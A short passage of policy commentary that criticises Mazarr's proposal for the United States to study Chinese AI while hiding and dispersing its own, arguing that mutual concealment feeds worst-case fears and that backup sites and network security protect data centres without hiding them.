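Two parts of Mazarr's proposal also conflict, because he wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would see less of the other's AI and could more easily imagine the worst. They could avoid much of this by relying on backup sites, spare equipment and better network security, which protect a data centre without concealing it.
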